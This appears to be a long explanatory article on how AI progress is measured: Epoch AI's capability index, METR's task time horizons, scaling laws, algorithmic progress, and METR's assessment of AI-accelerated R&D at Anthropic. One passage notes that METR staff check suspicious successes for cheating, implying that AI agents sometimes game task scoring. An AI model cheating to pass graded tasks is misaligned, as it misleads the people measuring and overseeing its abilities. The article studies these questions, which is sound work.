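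The recalculation is probably not the only cause of the November jump, because a second index also shows one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' own combined index. Voss gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on that index, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra. These points are not comparable with ECI points. The latest version of the index also covers only the newest models, so it can't show whether a gain of this size is unusual.

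The next few releases should settle much of this. The September line puts the record at 176 in June 2027, only slightly above today's. The record would reach about 182 if November brought a one-off jump and progress then continues at the old pace, or about 190 if the pace since June 2026 continues. Neighboring forecasts are 6 to 8 points apart, while a single frontier model's score is usually uncertain by about 3 points either way.

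## What does the length of tasks AI can finish show?

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon can double, because it measures models in hours of human work. On METR's tasks, most of them in software, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every four months counting only from 2023. This growth is exponential, and the latest results show no shift to linear growth. But by early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, and the estimates for those models became too rough to show whether growth over a few months was exponential or linear.

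### From stopwatch to time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average two and a half.

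Next, METR runs the model about six times on each task, letting it use tools and work through many steps. A program scores each attempt, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating. The AI's working time doesn't count toward the horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

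METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task and p is the model's probability of success. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

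Suppose a model makes 90 attempts at tasks of each length and gets these results:

| Human time | Successes out of 90 | Success rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 15 minutes | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 45 | 50% | Even |
| 2 hours | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 18 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Doubling the task's length halves the odds of success, so β = 0.693. The 50% horizon is one hour, so α = 4.094 with t in minutes, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A better model with twice the odds at every length would have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Real results don't fit the curve this exactly, so METR uses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

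Real curves are also flatter than this one. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%, a tenfold difference. The horizon for reliable work is therefore much shorter than the 50% figure reported in headlines.

The 50% is an average across tasks, not a model's chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that repeated attempts by one model at one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

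### Seven months, then about four

In its original paper, in March 2025, METR found that the length of tasks AI can finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 of the models. The yearly factors in this table are 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

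| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6× | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6× | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 10.2× | 88.6 days | 17.4× |

The agreement in the first row is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends start from the same three old estimates.

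The second row changed because the new tasks lowered the early estimates and raised the late ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* attributes these changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. New testing software had a smaller effect. The 95% range for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold a year.

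Doubling times get shorter down each column, as they would under hyperbolic growth, but a single speedup in 2024 would also produce this pattern, because periods that start later include less of the slower growth before it. A single speedup also fits the ECI, where reasoning models brought a faster pace that then held steady. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

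Linear growth can't explain the whole record. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and seven years later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than 14 doublings. A straight line between the two would have put GPT-4 at seven hours in March 2023, but METR measured about four minutes. METR also compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Growth could still have become linear recently, and METR has had the most trouble measuring recent models.

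### When the tasks ran out

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised figure as 12.0. The likely cause is a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. While the 50% horizon fell, the 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to 70, which is what would happen if the mistake had made the curve too flat. The model and its successes and failures had not changed, so the 2.5-hour difference came from how METR extended the curve into a range with few tasks.

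In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To estimate precisely the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and there were hardly any longer ones. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

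In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

To see how little such estimates reveal about the shape of growth, draw a straight line and an exponential from GPT-5's horizon to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval | Straight line | Exponential |
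|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 | 16 | 16 |

The straight line and the exponential both pass through every interval. They differ by at most about two hours, while the narrowest interval is six hours wide. If both continued for another year, the straight line would reach about 35 hours and the exponential about 150, but METR would need much longer tasks to tell which was right.

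The 80% horizon is a better guide for this period because it is short enough that METR has many tasks of similar length. It rose from about 37 seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly seven doublings in 35 months, or one every five months. So the exponential growth up to early 2026 did not depend on the few longest tasks.

Forecasters who extended the trend did not overestimate progress that winter. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. After seeing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

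### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They concluded that these abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved. The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old tasks, and open-ended work that a program can't simply mark right or wrong.

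On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task AI can finish has kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information's account of the results, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same pace the LessWrong post found before predicting a slowdown. Neither the slowdown nor any further acceleration has appeared yet.

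The result is also hard to reconcile with a turn to linear growth at the pace of 2025. Between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 2.0 hours to 5.3, or by about 5.4 hours a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 11 hours in November 2026, compared with the 40 or so in a working week. Linear growth would fit the result only if METR had overstated the difficulty of its longest tasks almost fourfold while getting the shorter ones about right. This is possible, since METR estimated the lengths of the new tasks, but it would be a large error.

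Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks, drawing on MIT Technology Review's report. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

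These failures are good evidence that success at week-long programming tasks doesn't carry over to all week-long work. We can't infer from them whether progress is exponential or linear, because models could be getting better at designing tests without yet producing a useful one. METR would need to repeat the tasks with later models to find a trend.

### The S-curve against later models

Ge and colleagues' S-curve can now be checked against a year of later results. Its inflection point is on 6 June 2025, and a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point. METR's estimates around that date, on the old tasks, were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve levels off at around three and a half hours.

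Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the paper's data, was already above that ceiling, at 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Its interval included the ceiling of three and a half hours, so this result alone would not have refuted the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger test, because the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. Part of the excess could come from the newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at about 5.4 hours, still well below the lower end of Claude Mythos Preview's interval, which is 8.5 hours.

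The paper's two-part model did better, but its forecast was also too low. It puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and it stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. On that trend, the horizon in July would have been five or six hours. Reasoning was then about halfway up its S-curve, so its remaining growth could at most double the total, and base ability had only a little growth left. By this rough calculation, the model levels off between 10 and 15 hours, whereas METR found a horizon of a working week in November.

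The exponential forecast that the paper argued against did no better. With task length doubling every seven months, it reaches only about nine hours by November 2026. Real models had exceeded both forecasts, so the date when the two were due to separate mattered little.

METR objects to fitting an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed, because small changes in the data can then move the estimated ceiling enormously. METR saw no slowing when it wrote this, but that sensitivity also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

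The paper's dates for the slowdown were wrong, but its argument that exponential growth needs a supply of new methods still stands. Doubling times should get longer as that supply runs out, and METR's estimates have instead become shorter since 2019. This doesn't guarantee another method as productive as reasoning, and when growth does slow, a lack of new methods may well be the reason.

### Can the human times be trusted?

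METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks had an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people had succeeded. The lack of measurements is therefore worst for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

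Errors in these times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. If every time was wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overstated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

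METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

An error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take could change the trend if it grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests, for example, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though no one can check this from METR's public data. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks take an average professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. If METR instead overestimated the longest tasks, the true horizon would be growing more slowly. METR could settle this by paying several people to spend a week or more on each long task, but that would be slow and expensive.

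### Is each doubling an equal step?

Even if the human times were measured perfectly, a doubling of the horizon might not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared this with the time people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

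The best models crossed the easy stretch in the period between GPT-4 in 2023 and the early reasoning models, so their later progress, from under an hour to several hours, is more impressive than the same number of doublings would have been earlier. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows whether longer tasks will follow the same pattern, and that a second easy stretch would let the horizon rise sharply with little improvement in the models.

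Cotra argues that the task lengths on METR's chart could explode after only modest improvements in the models, because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A person debugging a single test for an hour can't usefully share the work, since each step depends on the last. But a team can often split a month-long project into parts, and a project that takes one person several years nearly always breaks down into shorter ones. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage projects and hand out the pieces to others, and together they could make progress on software of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but the explosion could still happen if it worked even fairly well.

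METR tries to prevent this by excluding work that splits trivially into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Large software projects are only partly divisible. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead of one person, which would make divisible projects count as shorter.

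### Mostly software

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. Workers usually have less precise instructions and more background knowledge. METR compares the people it times to new hires or outside contractors, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

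METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the horizons differed widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds, so a doubling of the horizon has no clear meaning. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little relation between the two on video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same weak relation in 2026 across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

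Performance also drops when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites far shorter task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google. If this gap stayed the same from year to year, it would shrink every horizon by the same factor and growth would still be exponential. Naam argues that the gap has kept widening, which would change the shape of the growth.

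## Why can the same progress look linear on one chart and exponential on another?

Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, close to a straight line. Over much of the same period, the length of task that AI can finish doubled about three times a year, close to an exponential. Both descriptions can be right because ECI roughly tracks the logarithm of task length, so each doubling adds about the same number of points and steady doubling produces a nearly straight line on the index.

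### How many points make a doubling?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this link with the method behind the ECI. They took the models for which METR had published time horizons, fitted a formula to about 60% of them, and used the rest to check it. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Their formula is

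horizon in minutes = e^(3.69s − 4.58)

where s is the score on the paper's own scale. The horizon doubles whenever s rises by 0.19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points.

Dividing the index's 14 points a year by the number of doublings a year gives a similar answer. METR's trend for models since 2023 is about 2.8 doublings a year, which works out to 5 points per doubling. Epoch AI gave the same figure for the time when it launched the index. The pace METR found in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months, gives 4.2 points. The figure of 5 is probably a little high, because the 14 points a year describe reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, while METR's trend since 2023 includes the slower progress before them. METR's trend since 2024 gives only 3.4 points per doubling.

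The conversion from ECI scores to time horizons works better for trends than for single models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score about 150, yet METR estimates their horizons at 3.6 and 5.3 hours. The match is closer among one company's models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic's AECI accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Some of this agreement arises only because newer models do better on both measures.

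The two measures also share most of their mathematics. METR's curve for the odds of success can be written next to the ECI's:

METR: log odds = β(log₂h − log₂t)

ECI: log odds = a(θ − b)

In METR's version, the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time t that people need, and the model's ability is the logarithm of its horizon h. METR then undoes the logarithm and reports h in hours, while Epoch AI only rescales θ before reporting it. Much of the contrast between the two charts comes from this difference in reporting. The two abilities match, but this is an empirical finding. The algebra doesn't guarantee it, because Epoch AI never uses human working times.

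A third chart of the same progress could even show it levelling off. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* includes a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Suppose that chance halves every year:

| Year | Success in each minute | 50% time horizon | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 17 minutes | 0 |
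| 1 | 98% | 34 minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 69 minutes | 2 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 138 minutes | 3 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 277 minutes | 4 |

The success rate per minute approaches 100%, the horizon grows exponentially, and the number of doublings rises linearly. Real agents don't follow the model exactly. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

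### How computing power turns into scores

The inputs to AI have grown exponentially, and scaling laws describe what developers get for them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's error falls as training compute rises. The error, called the loss, is higher the less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A common form of the law is

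L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and A is a constant. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

Kaplan's exponent was 0.05, and his fit treated all the error as reducible. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. Later exponents are higher. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 0.093 on small models and list 0.154 for Hoffmann's work, which used different training text and split it into pieces differently.

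| Exponent | Cut in reducible error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Kaplan) | 11% | 1,000,000× |
| 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 19% | 1,700× |
| 0.154 (Hoffmann) | 30% | 90× |

With any of these exponents, each further cut of the same percentage costs the same multiplication of compute again.

Ho and colleagues found that capability scores similarly rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, a tenfold increase in compute raised the ECI score by about 9 points on average. Exponential growth in compute therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the index.

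### Better methods count as extra compute

Compute alone doesn't explain 14 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would add about 6 points a year by the Llama estimate, and many leading models have used less compute than that trend implies. Most of the remaining points have to come from better methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the factor by which that requirement has fallen. In Ord's example from early 2025, compute grew fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year.

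Estimates of the saving range from about 2 to 60 times a year. In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the training compute needed for a given loss halved every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on AI risk.)

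| Estimate | Saving per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Training compute, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | Training compute for a given loss |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Cost of running a model with a given score |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1–50×) | Training compute for a given capability score |
| MIRI | 60× | Least training compute yet used for a given score |

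The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, so matching an old level of performance takes much less compute than reaching a new one. The saving looks even larger if the large model's compute isn't counted. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier advances.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain in efficiency depends on how much compute is used. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time, measured the extra compute it then needed, and found that most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer that language models now use, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. But the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an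 easy target to 29 times at a harder one in their scaling experiments. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that all the improvements since 2012 together made training about 3,360 times as efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000.

A developer could therefore keep the same design, buy more compute each year, and still appear to make algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give an example using a recent type of Transformer. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at two times. The same models can therefore show exponential progress or none, depending on the baseline. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the extrapolation is long, but the problem with baselines doesn't depend on the exact figures.

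It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2. As a rough guess, the post attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to tuning the software to the hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found in small-scale experiments that better data mattered more than changes to the model, though they warn against reading the result naively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that different assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. Effective compute has clearly grown faster than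 compute, but nobody knows its growth rate well enough to say whether it has changed recently.

### Diminishing returns in error, but perhaps not in value

Ord sees the scaling laws as evidence of very poor returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would take such increases as a sign that an approach was failing. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step, but in Ord's view each step still requires a multiple of the compute used for the last.

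Gwern points out in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns to scaling have always diminished, so "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a straight line on the ECI is not disappointing when compute is growing exponentially.

A better reply, which Ord partly accepts, is that each step may become more valuable. Ho and colleagues' two formulas show how much the choice of output matters. The score rises with the logarithm of compute, and the horizon rises exponentially with the score, so the horizon rises as compute to the power 0.62. Ten times the compute cuts the error Kaplan measured by only 11%, but it makes the tasks a model can finish about four times as long.

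Doubling the horizon then takes about three times the compute. If a task twice as long is worth twice as much, returns still diminish, but far less steeply than when measured by loss. If it is worth more than three times as much, returns increase. The exponent is uncertain because it ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three Llama families, whose models are all much weaker than today's best. But the argument about diminishing returns depends on what longer tasks are worth, which neither the loss nor the ECI measures.

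### Is any scale the right one?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that we can't say whether AI ability itself grows linearly or exponentially, because we would need a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Lewis reviews the existing measures and finds that none qualifies.

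A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are better because a 100-point lead always means an expected score of about 64%. But they only measure the odds of winning, and a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't a thousand times better at coding. The loss in scaling laws can be measured precisely but, like reaction time in people, is only loosely connected to intelligence.

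On the ECI, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 73% to 88%, because the formula uses an S-curve. Epoch AI chose that curve by convention, and a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about as well. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve affects only the details, and is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. An early version of the ECI put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive.

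The time horizon has real units, but Lewis doubts that ability is proportional to hours. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about another 6% of METR's tasks, or roughly 14 of the 228, so the share of tasks completed rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take, because the time someone needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty and a less able person takes several times as long. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired when both did tasks from METR's own code.

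Lewis also argues that treating a model's time horizon as a direct measure of its ability leads to absurd results. The essay uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. By that measure, the 426-minute gain between the two models would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5.

This is a good argument against equating hours with ability, but it doesn't show that the growth in hours is an illusion. The same is true of anything that more than doubles, and nobody finds it absurd for the number of transistors on a chip. Employers care how long a task takes a person, whatever the reason. Lewis grants that economic measures are the least bad, because money is the natural unit of economic value.

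A commenter on the essay noted that even temperature isn't as simple as it looks, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists manage by using measures that suit the question, and we can do the same with AI. For example, we can ask how soon AI will finish tasks that take a person a month. That question has an answer, while the question of whether ability is growing exponentially may not.

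### What a change of scale cannot alter

The answer to that second question is the same on every chart. A straight line on the ECI and the matching exponential curve in hours reach any given level on the same date. Changing the scale also doesn't change the order of the models, and a period with no progress stays flat. If one developer reaches another's level eight months later, the gap is eight months on any scale.

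The bend of a curve has no such protection. Let y be the index and let z = g(y) be the same progress on another scale, where g is smooth and always rising. Then

dz/dt = g′(y)·dy/dt

d²z/dt² = g″(y)·(dy/dt)² + g′(y)·d²y/dt²

If y follows a straight line, the last term is zero, and whether z bends up or down depends only on g″, which describes the scale and not the AI. Gentle curvature on one chart is therefore weak evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

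A sudden change of pace is different. At the moment of the break, y has one value, so g′(y) is the same just before it and just after. It multiplies both slopes and cancels out of their ratio. Suppose the index speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year without a jump. At that moment the horizon is 30 minutes and the model scores 50% on a benchmark that separates models about as gradually as WeirdML does:

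| Scale | Just before the break | Just after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| Time horizon | 28 minutes a year | 65 minutes a year | 2.3 |
| Benchmark score | 12 percentage points a year | 28 percentage points a year | 2.3 |

The rule holds only at the break, because the slopes on a curved scale soon change again. It also fails if progress jumps, as it does in Epoch AI's September figures, where the reasoning models start almost 5 points above the older line. The jump would remain on any smooth scale, but the ratio of 14 to 6 might change. Ho and colleagues fitted lines that meet, and found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, close to the 1.75 they calculate from METR's doubling times.

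A sharp break is better evidence than a gentle bend, but it can still be a false alarm. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace hadn't changed. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

Lewis suspects that the scale itself also has a kink in 2024. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were good at. METR's tasks have a similar kink where very short software tasks give way to longer ones. Counting Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If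 both measures have a kink at the same point, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, since the ECI's formula is designed to allow for benchmarks that separate models more sharply.

The ECI scores give Lewis some support. Models without reasoning also seem to have sped up. The best of them gained 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 more by February 2025. A kink in the scale would produce this pattern, but so would better training data, and GPT-4's score at the start is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Weaker developers' scores could help distinguish these explanations. Each developer's progress should appear to speed up at about the same score if the scale has a kink, or at about the same date if better methods spread through the industry in 2024.

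## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of feedback. But feedback leads to runaway progress only if better AI adds to research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and the public evidence can't show whether it does.

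### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

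The main measurement is the AECI, which adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks and unreleased models to the ECI, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
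| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one. METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a serious complication. METR offers two explanations for it, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.9 is the better guide.

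METR then guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

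Readers can inspect the AECI chart and redraw its trend lines, but they can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. That figure is best treated as an informed guess by people who saw the evidence. METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to read it.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatic acceleration" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated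 from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's private estimates were therefore close to METR's, although both relied partly on the same data.

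### One jump or a steeper line?

The same AECI scores also fit a one-time jump from one unusually large model, combined with an only moderately steeper trend.

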